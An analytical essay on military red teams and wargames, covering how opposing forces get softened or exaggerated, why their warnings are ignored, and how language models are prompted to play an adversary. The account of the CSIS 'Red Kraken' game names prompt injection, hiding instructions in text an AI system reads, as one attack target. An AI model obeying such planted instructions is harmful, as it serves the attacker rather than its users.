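Better-documented examples come from the years just before 2002. Sandoz, who led the red side in Joint Forces Command's missile-hunting experiment of 1999 and 2000, listed the limits on the red players and usually explained them. They could not use their air defences aggressively, because Blue would then have learned less about managing its sensors. They had to keep firing at a certain pace and could not launch from towns or forests. In some trials, the controllers limited their use of hidden sites for reloading. The simulation could also handle only a limited amount of ordinary traffic for the launchers to hide in.

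Nearly all of these limits made it easier to find missiles, which was the task the experiment studied. The red players still adapted by firing in salvos and moving more of their preparations into towns, and Blue's sensors did worse. The main difference from Millennium Challenge is that Sandoz published the limits, along with countermeasures that Red had invented but not played, such as electronic decoys and disposable launchers, so readers can tell what the results leave out.

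The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 went wrong even though nobody changed the enemy's orders. It began on the brink of war, and Blue had to decide very quickly to avoid heavy losses in the first exchanges. Control had a few experts play the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to be quick and aggressive. Blue struck first and won overwhelmingly. The official assessment afterwards strongly favoured fast, networked command, but Rubel thinks the unrealistic leadership made that finding worthless.

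In the 2000 game, a real president might have hesitated, which could have let the enemy strike first. In a more recent game that Sullivan describes, a senior Pentagon appointee playing the president annoyed Blue's planners by withholding permission to strike a nuclear-armed enemy while thinking it over.

Rubel also explains why such things happen without bad faith. In a game that umpires judge freely, control may need a certain situation to exist by a certain turn, so the umpires start with that situation and work backwards to battle results that would plausibly produce it. The game can still be useful, because players may discover a hole in a plan, but it can no longer show who would have won. If control keeps forbidding reasonable moves, the people playing Red may also become cynical and stop trying, and then the sponsor learns very little even from the moves they are free to make.

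### How an enemy goes soft without orders

Often nobody has to intervene, because the enemy is already mild when the game begins.

The choice of players can by itself weaken Red. Officers tend to underrate weapons that their own service doesn't use. Rielage, in the U.S. Naval Institute article on getting Red right, gives the example of missiles fired from the shore at ships. Almost no American naval officer has operated a modern one, so Americans playing Red tend to use them as long-range coastal guns instead of combining them with aircraft and ships in one attack.

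*Being "Red"* (Rosenberg, 1988) reports that because students at the Naval War College played both sides for decades, the games often became contests between two American commanders who wanted to beat each other. Neither had much reason to fight as a foreign commander would if it meant losing. The college got a permanent opposition team only in 1976.

China's navy, which calls its own side Red and the enemy Blue, has had the same trouble with mirror-imaging as the Americans. According to Sullivan, Rear Admiral Shen Jinlong, who once ran its command college at Nanjing, complained that the two sides in the navy's games "were like twins", with the same equipment, style of fighting and way of thinking. The navy set up a Blue Team Center at the college to study how Americans think.

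The enemy side can also be too weak because its designers include only what intelligence has confirmed. Sandoz distinguished the threat for which there is evidence from what an enemy could build with available technology and how it might adapt to American methods. Sandoz wrote that the "validated threat" behind most American weapons programmes was usually just the first of these. The missile experiment was set around 2015, but the intelligence estimates covered only the next three to five years. With those alone, the designers would have tested the sensors of 2015 against the missile force of about 2004. They brought in scientists and people who tested missile tactics in the field to estimate how that force might change over the remaining decade. Their estimates were guesses, but they were more likely to be right than assuming the enemy would stay the same.

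Secrecy has a similar effect. The Naval War College's opposition team knew a great deal about the Soviet navy from secret sources, but few of the games were classified highly enough for the team to discuss it. According to Rosenberg, the team sometimes had to play the Soviet side less accurately than it could have, because a very well-informed move might have revealed how the Americans knew. The team could hardly tell the Blue players which moves these were. In 1985, one member of the team worried about leaving senior officers with "a certain perception of how Red is going to fight" when the evidence did not support every decision.

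Documented cases of organisers dropping a move because it was too provocative are hard to find, perhaps because such moves disappear before anyone writes them down. The nearest example is the Soviet opening attack. Many of the college's smaller games began after the war had started, with a scenario in which Blue had survived the first Soviet strike in reasonable shape. A devastating strike would have left no game to play. The Soviet navy put great weight on its first salvo and would have tried to make it devastating. The college later ran games specifically about that attack, but people who played only the ordinary games missed what might have been the worst part of the war.

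The same scenarios also made the Soviet Union too aggressive. Since the United States never started the war in these games, the designers often had to make the Soviets start it, without a good explanation of why they would. Blue therefore faced an enemy that was more reckless than the real one but hit less hard.

### The enemy made too strong

Players can exaggerate the enemy even when the scenario does not. In the first Global War Games, from 1979 to 1983, the students who played Red concentrated on Blue weaknesses they already knew about and ignored Red's own limitations. According to the official history, cited by Rielage, this made Red's tactics rigid and led it into operations that the assessors thought very unlikely in reality. Rubel adds that players on any side take more risks than real commanders would, because nobody dies, no subordinates protest, and players don't have to live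 with the consequences after the last turn.

Very good red players also exaggerate the enemy's skill. Observers from the Pentagon once asked Sullivan how much better the red team was than the real enemy would be. Sullivan replied that it was probably better, because the team had fought Blue so often that Sullivan could have taken over as Blue's commander on the spot. A real enemy also studies its opponent, but it does not attend the post-game discussion. This may suit a sponsor who wants a hard test, but it is a problem for one who wants to know how the war would go.

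The best-known case of an exaggerated enemy comes from an intelligence exercise rather than a wargame. In 1976 a board of outside advisers to the president persuaded George Bush, then director of the CIA, to try an experiment in "competitive analysis". Panels of outsiders would use the agency's secret data to write their own assessment of Soviet nuclear forces, in competition with its analysts. The panel on Soviet objectives became known as Team B. No one played a Soviet leader, but the panel had to decide what the enemy wanted, as any red cell must before its first move.

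Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging and of looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation. Its own report emphasized the view that Moscow was building up its missiles to be able to strike first and destroy American nuclear weapons before they could be used. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues that even if the Soviets could have threatened America's land-based missiles in theory, an attack would have been a huge gamble, and the United States would still have had formidable forces to retaliate with. He also doubts that this theoretical ability would have gained Moscow anything politically. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a critical article, *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, and asked whether the panel had contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s.

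The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the panel, crediting it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. It argues that American analysts still make some of the errors the panel identified, including mirror-imaging and paying too little attention to an adversary's culture and politics. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which investigated the exercise, took a position in between in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. It found that outside review was a legitimate idea and that Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but that the board and the director had set up the exercise so that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. Senators Gary Hart, Daniel Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop added separate views.

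The committee's criticism seems the most useful one for anybody choosing a red cell. Team B could be right that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans and still be wrong about what they thought. Showing that an analyst has wrongly assumed the enemy thinks the way the analyst does removes a bad reason for believing that the enemy is cautious, but it isn't evidence that the enemy plans to attack. A panel with a wider range of members would have had somebody to point this out.

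### Where Red may win

The US Army keeps a permanent opposing force at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. Its soldiers fight visiting units and are supposed to beat them if they can. Sandoz groups it with the navy's aggressor squadron in Nevada as thinking opponents against which the services train and test their units. China also formed dedicated units in 2014 to play the enemy. They now work at centres that broadly resemble the American ones, and some opposing forces are reportedly as small as a platoon, according to T2COM (2026), a US Army command.

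I suspect the army tolerates this at Fort Irwin, though Joint Forces Command could not in 2002, mostly because different people suffer the consequences of a defeat.

A battalion that loses at Fort Irwin still gets the training it came for, and nobody proposes to abolish it. When a new concept loses, the defeat hurts the people who wrote it and the budget that depends on it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute column, the administration in 2002 was betting that speed and information could replace mass, and had already cancelled a heavy howitzer on those grounds. A sunken fleet gave everyone who disagreed an argument against that bet. The website StrategyPage (2003) claimed more crudely, and without evidence, that generals hate to see "a bunch of wise guys" tear up their plans in public.

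A training centre can also hold another battle the next month, but Millennium Challenge had transport aircraft for only 36 hours and no second attempt. The opposing force at Fort Irwin does not belong to the commander it fights, whereas Van Riper's chief of staff belonged to Joint Forces Command.

Training exercises do not always allow a strong enemy. The American fleet's exercises at sea have mostly used a scripted one. Sandoz's experiment, despite its limits, let Red seriously undermine a concept. Whether an event is called training or an experiment seems to matter less than whether someone needs a particular result by a particular day.

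### When to expect it

The risk is highest when the people who own an idea also control the umpires. Downes-Martin (2014) writes in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* that the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor often try to influence a game, even during play. All three have a conflict of interest, and they are not usually experts in wargames. Rank can also distort the red side from within. Rielage has seen a senior but inexperienced member of a red cell push games to questionable outcomes by force of personality.

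The problem is worse in expensive games. Once a sponsor has invested heavily in a game, Rubel notes, few people have any incentive to criticize it, and office politics too often determines how its quality is judged. If the game is run only once, nobody can tell an unlucky roll from a real weakness, so an umpire who wants to discard a result will always have an excuse. Free adjudication allows the umpire to do so, particularly if nobody records the original result from the dice or simulation.

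Repeating a game helps only if the players change. Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled the findings of many wargames and gave more weight to those that came up most often. But the same senior experts attended game after game and made the same comments, so the system was largely counting their opinions repeatedly.

Softening and exaggeration are both more common when there is little evidence about the enemy, as with any navy that has not fought a major battle in decades. A sponsor with a plan to approve will tend to get an enemy that the plan can beat, while a sponsor who picks panelists because they are alarmed about the enemy will tend to get an alarming one.

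## Why are red cells' findings ignored, and when are they heeded?

A red cell can play without interference, under a fair umpire, and still change nothing. Sometimes nobody passes its finding to the decision-maker. Sometimes the decision-maker hears the finding and thinks it is wrong, or agrees with it and goes ahead anyway. People call all of these findings "ignored", but better reporting helps only when the finding never reached the decision-maker, and better evidence does little when the decision-maker already agrees.

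The Pentagon's games about the Vietnam War are a good case for telling these apart, because historians can compare the games' reports with what officials wrote to one another at the time.

### Bombing North Vietnam in the Pentagon basement

Between 1962 and 1967 the Joint Staff, which works for the heads of the American armed services, ran ten games about Southeast Asia, all named Sigma. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion with three historians, each team played a government and sent its moves in writing to control, which replied with the next part of the story.

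The 1964 games mattered most because President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were then considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. They hoped Hanoi would stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, to protect its new factories.

The first game that year ran from 6 to 9 April. It had three sides of about fifteen players each and free adjudication, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. Ford, a CIA officer who worked on Vietnam at the time, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the players were mid-ranking and that some on the Blue side were true believers in air power. When Blue bombed, Red took heavy damage but put more military pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

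In September the Joint Staff tried again with much more senior players. General Earle Wheeler, one of the country's top officers, led the team playing North Vietnam. Robert Johnson, a former State Department official, said that Hanoi "did not knuckle under" and sent more troops south (Kempster, 1985, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*). The game ended with Blue still bombing and South Vietnam worse off than ever.

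Red's reasoning had been on record since 1962. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes that year's red team, which aimed "to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to aim not to lose.

In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of the North and landed marines in the South. It eventually sent more than 500,000 troops. Ford notes that the real campaign somewhat resembled the one Blue had tried in the April game.

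### Findings that never arrived

Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results of the games got past Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to President Lyndon Johnson. Robert Johnson, who was not related to the president, believed that the president had probably read the results, but he was speaking two decades later. The president may well not have known about the games, though the lack of evidence doesn't prove that.

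Military officers of every view had trouble getting their advice to the president. Schlosser's *Counselor of War* describes how General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until mid-1964, tended to present his own views to the president as if all the chiefs shared them. General Wallace Greene, the head of the Marine Corps, complained that Taylor's reports from the White House were also inaccurate. Greene wanted more force in Vietnam, so the problem did not affect only pessimists.

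Officials could also soften a warning or restrict who saw it. In early 1963 CIA analysts drafted an estimate listing South Vietnam's "very great weaknesses". Ford writes that John McCone, the agency's director, told them to check it with people "who really know the Vietnam scene", and that these were the officials responsible for the policy. The published version said that communist progress had been "blunted". Less than four weeks later, riots in the city of Hue began the crisis that ended with the murder of South Vietnam's president. In March 1964 Robert Johnson led a study whose members concluded that bombing would not work. Their superiors restricted it so tightly that George Ball, the under secretary of state, got a copy only when somebody slipped it to him later that year.

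The clearest evidence that some findings are never delivered comes from cyber red teams, which test computer systems by attacking them, because auditors have checked what happens to their reports. *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, examined four such teams and the organisations they had tested. After attacking one air base's network, the Air Force team left 14 of its 28 findings out of the report because its commander thought them too minor. One of the 14 was that somebody had stored information from a secret network on an unclassified one. A military headquarters in Kansas received a briefing but no written report.

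The Army and Air Force teams had also agreed not to release their reports outside the units they tested. That might make a unit more willing to invite a red team in, but it lets the unit decide who hears about its weaknesses.

A more notorious case is the red team of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose undercover agents tried to get weapons and imitation bombs past airport security before September 2001. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that they usually succeeded. He said managers told the team not to write up its findings or return to the worst airports to check for improvement, and later began warning airports before tests. Dzakovic was not a neutral source, since he had filed a formal complaint against the agency. But the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, announced in 2003 that an investigation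 had confirmed gross mismanagement of the team.

If that is right, the FAA case involves two failures. Airports and the public did not hear the findings because the team was not allowed to report them. Dzakovic said the senior managers knew about them perfectly well.

### Reasons for not believing a game

General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, attended the closing discussion of the April 1964 game and furiously accused its organisers of rigging it. After Millennium Challenge, the red side made the same accusation. According to Schneider and Ganz, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also dismissed the Sigma games, on the grounds that they gave too little weight to air power or too much to human emotion.

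LeMay's objection had some merit. Under free adjudication, bombing failed because the umpires thought it would. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel that several of the red players had commissioned or heard a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Air Force, and that the study also influenced control's rulings. RAND's researchers had interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and concluded that the guerrillas were highly motivated. The game therefore largely reproduced RAND's view rather than independently confirming it. Still, RAND had interviewed the enemy, which LeMay does not seem to have done, and such interviews are better evidence than the Air Force's faith in bombing. A sponsor could make much the same objection as LeMay's to an AI red cell by pointing to its training text.

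The historian Mark Moyar raised a better objection at the same panel. The Sigma games mostly tested graduated pressure, which meant starting with light bombing and threatening more. The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit the North hard from the start, and Moyar thinks the games would have been much more useful if they had tested that, along with an invasion of the North. An officer who fully believed the Sigma reports could therefore conclude that the United States should bomb harder. Moyar points out that Hanoi agreed to a peace after the heaviest bombing, in 1972.

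The strongest reply came from two CIA officers who had played in the April 1964 game. They argued in a private memo to McCone that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from inside South Vietnam, so even cutting off all support from the North would not ensure victory. If they were right, the amount of bombing hardly mattered. Moyar disagrees with their view of the war, noting that by 1965 the North was sending whole divisions south.

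The blog A Horse of Peas (2009) sensibly argues that officials were right to doubt that a game could predict a war, but wrong not to re-examine the assumptions that the game had called into question.

### Believing the warning and going ahead

McCone and Ball wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". That October Ball also wrote a 67-page critique of the policy, which by his account Rusk and Bundy dismissed as a diversion from the question of how to win.

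President Johnson may not have needed a wargame to learn that Vietnam was quicksand. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* assumes he knew, and asks why he went in. Moyar argues that Johnson expected a long, bloody war but thought leaving would be worse, because he feared that other Asian countries would fall to communism. Schneider says most of the Sigma games took this "domino theory" for granted. Those games could therefore show officials that bombing was likely to fail, but not that any other choice would be better.

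This was a serious gap, because officials did not think they had another choice. Robert Johnson told Kempster that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative", and admitted that his own committee had been unable to suggest one. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the government had "run out of alternatives other than pressures", and bombing would at least "make it look like we tried". A main point of The New York Times's 1971 report on that history was that the bombing had begun although the intelligence agencies judged that it would not stop Hanoi.

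General Greene's case shows that someone can recommend a policy while doubting that it will work. In May 1963 he told the Army War College that bombing Hanoi would probably not stop the North, and that in ten years the Americans might have to "get out like the French did". The following January, after South Vietnam's government had fallen and he had visited the country, he recommended bombing the North immediately. According to Schlosser, Greene still doubted that this would bring victory.

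By the summer of 1965 the games no longer mattered. That year's game began on 26 July, days after the meetings at which Johnson had largely decided to send large numbers of troops. The organisers had planned a session of several hours for senior officials, but it lasted thirty minutes. The game's director complained about this in three paragraphs of the final report.

Schneider suspects that the Sigma games served to keep the chiefs busy until after the November election. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and another senior official, later described the planning of spring 1964 in similar terms, as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Schneider's hypothesis would explain why so many important people kept playing games whose results nobody used.

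Cyber red teams are a useful comparison because hardly anyone can dispute whether the attackers got in. Even so, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the six tested organisations had not properly fixed 15 of 59 weaknesses, and that none had tracked or reported them properly. Some staff had wrongly assumed that a colleague had fixed the problem. Others had no money to fix it, could not work out a solution, or had never heard of the finding. The auditors' summary of the reasons does not include disagreement with the red team.

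The same figures mean that the organisations had dealt with 44 of the 59, or about three-quarters:

59 − 15 = 44

44 ÷ 59 ≈ 0.75

That is a much better record than wargames seem to have, but the improvement did not last or spread. In a follow-up audit published in 2020, the inspector general's office found that parts of the department were still not consistently fixing what red teams had found, including weaknesses from the earlier audit.

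An organisation can also accept a finding but record it where it has no consequences. The Defense Science Board described this happening in American missile defence. Red teams identified decoys and other tricks an enemy might use, and officials added them to a list of threats for evaluating the system. But engineers designed the system to meet a different list, drawn from intelligence, so the red teams' list had little effect.

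### Testing the explanations

The Defense Science Board thought that red teams fail for several reasons besides capture by the bureaucracy and distance from the decision. They may have no clear objective and not take the job seriously. They may have too little contact with Blue and become "just another sideline critic". They may also leak and lose decision-makers' trust. The board thought the organisation's culture mattered most, and admitted that the organisations most in need of a red team often have a culture hostile to it.

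The book *Red Team* (2015), from which Zenko adapted the article on Millennium Challenge, has a similar list of six practices. The boss must want a red team. It should be independent but know the organisation from the inside. Its members should be sceptical but tactful, and they should vary their methods so that nobody can predict them. Leaders must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. And an organisation should not use red teams so often that they become a burden.

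Most of this advice concerns the red team itself, but the Sigma games suggest that the team is not usually the problem. The red players in September 1964 were senior, well informed and drawn from several agencies. They worked in the same building as the people they were trying to warn, and they don't appear to have leaked anything. They still had no effect on the policy. The advice fits the FAA case better, because Dzakovic's team had some independence but nobody powerful to protect it. It also fits the cyber teams that let the units they tested control their reports, which is a mild form of capture.

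Zenko's point about willingness to hear bad news fits every case, and he says much the same of Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, after Millennium Challenge. But that is almost the same as saying that leaders ignore red cells when they don't want to listen, and it doesn't explain what might make them want to.

One factor in whether leaders heed a red cell is whether they have an alternative course of action. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several advisers disliked the State Department's draft reply to the Soviet leader. President Kennedy sent two of them, his brother Robert and Theodore Sorensen, to write a different one, then compared the drafts and signed theirs. The board counts this as a success for red teaming, though nobody played the enemy. Ball's memos in 1964 were at least as well argued, but they offered Johnson mainly a choice between kinds of defeat.

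A red cell's findings are also more likely to be heeded when it reports to someone who has the power to act and no stake in the plan. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to look for ways the Soviet Union might find its missile submarines. Its staff had steady funding and access to the details of the submarines, and they answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. It was still running thirty years later. Its findings also rested on physics, which leaves less room to argue about how an enemy thinks.

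Access and authority may matter more than a convincing demonstration. For over ten years, the missile defence agency gave small groups of young officers and engineers an unclassified problem and asked them to build a device that would defeat the system. Several of their devices worked in real flight tests, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the programme had made much difference to missile defence.

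Officials from Joint Forces Command told the board that red teams should start before large sums, "and therefore egos / careers", are committed to a concept. That is good advice, though the April 1964 game was early enough and its timing did not help. Time does seem to have helped the Naval War College. Between 1923 and 1935 it ran a series of games in which aircraft carriers proved able to operate on their own. The results influenced what the navy bought, and no single game had to overturn anybody's plan.

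Taking part in the game also makes some people more likely to heed red's findings. B. B. Bell, who lost the fleet in Millennium Challenge, estimated afterwards that he had set up at least twenty red teams in later commands. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's senior leaders, who had not been on the losing side, and never got a response. But McGeorge Bundy took part in the Sigma games and still thought them too pessimistic.

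### Did Proud Prophet change minds?

The game most often credited with changing policy is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, secretly made the American decisions. The American side tried ideas from the strategy of the time, including limited nuclear strikes meant to show resolve. The Soviet side answered with more nuclear weapons, and the game ended in a general nuclear war that killed about half a billion people in the first exchanges. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor whose 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age* made the game widely known, argued that it shocked American leaders into dropping these ideas and talking less loosely about nuclear war.

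This is plausible. Weinberger and Vessey could change policy themselves, so nobody had to bring them the finding or persuade a superior. They could also just stop doing something, which is easier than finding a new way to save South Vietnam.

The evidence is thin, however, and depends heavily on Bracken's account. The government released the official report only decades later, with much of it blacked out. President Reagan had already said in April 1982, fourteen months before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Events in the autumn of 1983 gave the administration other reasons for caution, including the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Proud Prophet probably strengthened a change that had already begun.

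The leaders also saw only one run. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) reports on a more recent study that simulated a war between the United States and China fifteen times. Three of the games ended in general nuclear war. The scenario and rules were different, but if the odds in 1983 were similar, Weinberger could easily have played a game that ended without nuclear war and come away reassured.

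### The warnings that were wrong

Books about red teams tell many stories of accurate warnings that were ignored. These stories make red cells look better than they are, because people remember a warning when disaster follows and forget it when the plan works.

The distortion could be large. Suppose that red cells issue 100 warnings, of which 30 are right, and that sponsors ignore 60 of the 100 without any skill at telling which are which, so that they ignore about 18 good warnings and 42 bad ones. Historians would write about the 18, and their readers would conclude that an ignored red cell is nearly always right, even though only about 30% of the ignored warnings were right.

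Retellings of the Sigma games tend to pick out the forecasts that came true. They often mention that one game had marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they really did. But many of the players were helping to plan the real operations, so it is not surprising that Blue's moves resembled them. The retellings seldom mention that the 1965 game, according to Schneider, was about bombing bringing China into the war. China did send engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam, but it never sent an army to fight the Americans as it had in Korea. Schneider thinks the umpires mostly "hunched in the correct direction", and that a hundred more runs might have come out very differently.

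The CIA's sceptics were not always right. According to an article the CIA published on why its analysts doubted the war, some of them became stuck in a gloomy view, and a few of the agency's judgments "badly missed the boat". Team B, a red team, also gave a warning in 1976, but it exaggerated Soviet intentions.

Even heeding the FAA's team might not have prevented the attacks of September 2001. Its agents tested whether screeners would catch guns and bombs, but the hijackers seem to have relied mainly on small knives, many of which the rules then allowed passengers to carry. Better screening might still have discouraged them.

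The cyber audits are better evidence than any of these stories because the auditors checked what had happened to all 59 findings. A sponsor could do the same for wargames by recording every warning on the day the red cell gives it and checking some years later which ones were right.

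## How is a language model made to play an adversary?

A language model playing red has only its training and the text it is sent, whereas a human player brings habits from a career and can ask control what a vague briefing means. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so on every turn a program has to put the whole situation into a new prompt, send it to the model and pass the answer to the umpire.

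The prompt usually contains a scenario describing the crisis and the forces, a persona describing the character the model should play, an objective for that character, and a record of earlier turns that serves as memory. It ends with a question about the next move, which the model answers by choosing from a menu or writing free text.

### One turn of the island game

Suppose the navy in the island game replaces its four red players with a language model. On the third day, the program sends the model the prompt below. Italics mark the words a person wrote.

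> *You command the navy of a country that has claimed the island for forty years. You have six missile boats, two minelayers and a few patrol aircraft. You think the island's ally will give up if landing troops becomes too costly.*
>
> *Your aim is to keep foreign troops off the island without starting a wider war.*
>
> Day 3. Your aircraft have found five transports 200 miles east of the island, heading for its port.
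>
> *What orders do you give for the next 24 hours? Answer in no more than 100 words.*

Only the "Day 3" paragraph comes from the play itself. The program took it from a record of what Red's aircraft could see, so it leaves out Blue's second convoy. A person chose to keep a separate record for each side. With a single shared record, Red would know everything Blue had done.

The model outputs a move in which the minelayers mine the approach to the port that night while the missile boats stay in harbour. The result depends on how the designer chose to adjudicate. Under fixed rules written by a person, the program turns the move into numbers, say 60 mines, rolls against a table of likely losses, also written by a person, and reports one transport sunk and the port shut for five days. A human umpire might rule that Blue's escorts would have spotted the minelayers. A second language model, acting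 as umpire, might generate a paragraph in which news of the mines gets out and the convoy turns back. The program adds the result to the record and the next turn begins.

The model wrote fewer than a hundred words, and a designer had already created most of the enemy those words describe. The missile boats might have left harbour if the phrase "without starting a wider war" had been omitted.

A change of that size can decide a game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the result illustrates the effect but doesn't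 measure it reliably.

### Menus and free text

Many experiments have made the model choose from a menu. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) mentions one with 7 kinds of move, one with 27, and one made up of 21 choices between two options. Kenneth Payne's 2026 tournament of simulated nuclear crises also used a menu. Menus make it easy to compare hundreds of runs, and they stop the model from ordering something impossible. But if the designer leaves mines off the menu, Red cannot mine the port, and because Control never has to forbid it, there is no ruling for anyone to object to.

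Free text allows any move, but it gives the umpire more power, because the umpire has to decide what the words mean in the game. Hogan and Brennen chose free text for Snow Globe, a program they wrote at IQT Labs, part of a non-profit organisation that invests in technology for the CIA and other agencies.

### Snow Globe

Snow Globe gives each player a prompt containing the game's history, the player's persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Another model acts as control, or umpire, and is told to weave all the players' plans "into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". A good umpire must also produce events that no leader ordered, such as riots. Hogan and Brennen expected this to be difficult, but they only had to add the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." In their sample turn, a president and a premier, both peace-minded, respond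 cautiously to a province's declaration of independence, and the umpire adds that several of the province's leaders have defected.

The umpire sometimes repeats itself from turn to turn or invents plans that a player never made. A human red commander would complain about the invented plans, but a model might read them in its record on the next turn and continue from there.

To test whether personas mattered, Hogan and Brennen wrote two for each leader in that crisis. The "dove" was to avoid war at all costs, and the "hawk" was to pursue its national goal even if that meant starting one. They ran each pairing 20 times:

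| Leaders | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

Hogan and Brennen treated this as a test of realism, though they warned against trusting the exact probabilities. The test mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. Sponsors of many real games want to learn whether the enemy would go to war, but here the designers had already written most of the answer into the persona.

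Snow Globe can also use several models to play one government. Each has its own persona and answers separately, and then a designated leader combines the answers into one. The island's hostile neighbour could have an admiral, a foreign minister and a president, which might bring out disagreements that would not appear with a single persona. However, the members do not argue with one another, and the leader can drop a minority view.

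They may also be more alike than their titles suggest. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project between IQT and the CIA. Before its first game, the project team surveyed the participants and built each of them a personal AI assistant, and was surprised at how similarly the assistants behaved. A designer could get more variety by giving each member a different model, which Snow Globe allows.

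The choice of model also affects the enemy's character. The project tried personas of historical foreign leaders, written from public sources such as Wikipedia. With Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a gaming laptop, players often drifted towards negotiation even when this did not fit the persona. This happened less with GPT-3.5, a larger model. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but a team that picked a small model to keep secret material on its own computers could have ended up with a milder enemy by accident.

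A big advantage of Snow Globe is that a designer can create a player in minutes by typing a few sentences. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation built a wargame with computer players that followed hand-written rules, and in one progress report its researchers expected that building fewer than half a dozen models of how a side might escalate would take them most of 1984. With Snow Globe, the designer can skip working out how the enemy would react to each kind of attack, and the model will use its training to fill in whatever the designer leaves out.

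IQT has since stopped work on the public version, which it archived on 18 March 2026, according to a copy of the code's web page, IQT Labs' *Snow Globe*.

### Adding doctrine and past cases

The simplest AI adversary is an off-the-shelf model with a prompt. Wolfe's Arctic game with NATO officers added a numerical weighting of Russia's priorities to ChatGPT's instructions. A designer who wants more detail can give the model the enemy's military doctrine and records of its past behaviour. This is usually done either with a program that searches a library of documents on each turn and copies relevant passages into the prompt, or by training the model further on the documents, which changes the model itself.

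On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran a game with an adversary of this kind. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by two of its directors, describes the game. Members of two US House committees, from both parties, played Washington, and an AI agent, also named Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS built the agent from Chinese doctrine, more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations and studies of cyber strategy, including CSIS's own. Another agent helped it by predicting American moves. CSIS says the Red Kraken agent was "trained" on this material but does not say which of the two methods it used.

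The story began in summer 2027, with China holding its largest military exercise around Taiwan and in effect quarantining the island. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need to send forces. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five involved AI and data: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics planning software, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read). A side won a target by having at least three more tokens on it than its opponent.

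In the first move, the Americans spread their tokens over both kinds of target. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and closed or slowed them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. In the second move, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with ports and government customers. In the third move, the Americans again defended widely but left AI logistics software undefended. Red Kraken attacked that software and corrupted the data it uses to forecast demand and route cargo.

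People at CSIS had made a series of choices that influenced these moves:

| What people chose | Likely effect on Red |
|---|---|
| A crisis in which China is already preparing cyberattacks | Red has little reason to consider holding back |
| Documented operations as source material | Red learns from attacks that somebody discovered |
| Ten targets, all connected with moving forces and cargo | Red cannot attack hospitals or banks, for example |
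| A winning margin of three tokens | Red gains by concentrating |
| Red responds to the American defences | Red can aim at gaps |
| One game of three moves | Nobody can tell Red's habits from chance |

The scoring rule probably explains a lot. CSIS does not say how many tokens each side had, but suppose it was 20. If the Americans put two on every target, Red can put five on each of four targets and nothing on the rest:

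5 − 2 = 3, so Red wins those four

2 − 0 = 2, so the Americans win none of the other six

Game theorists call a contest like this a Colonel Blotto game. Any sensible attacker would concentrate against a widely spread defence, whether it was China or any other country. The account also leaves out how the game turned tokens into days of delay at a port, which a person or program had to decide too.

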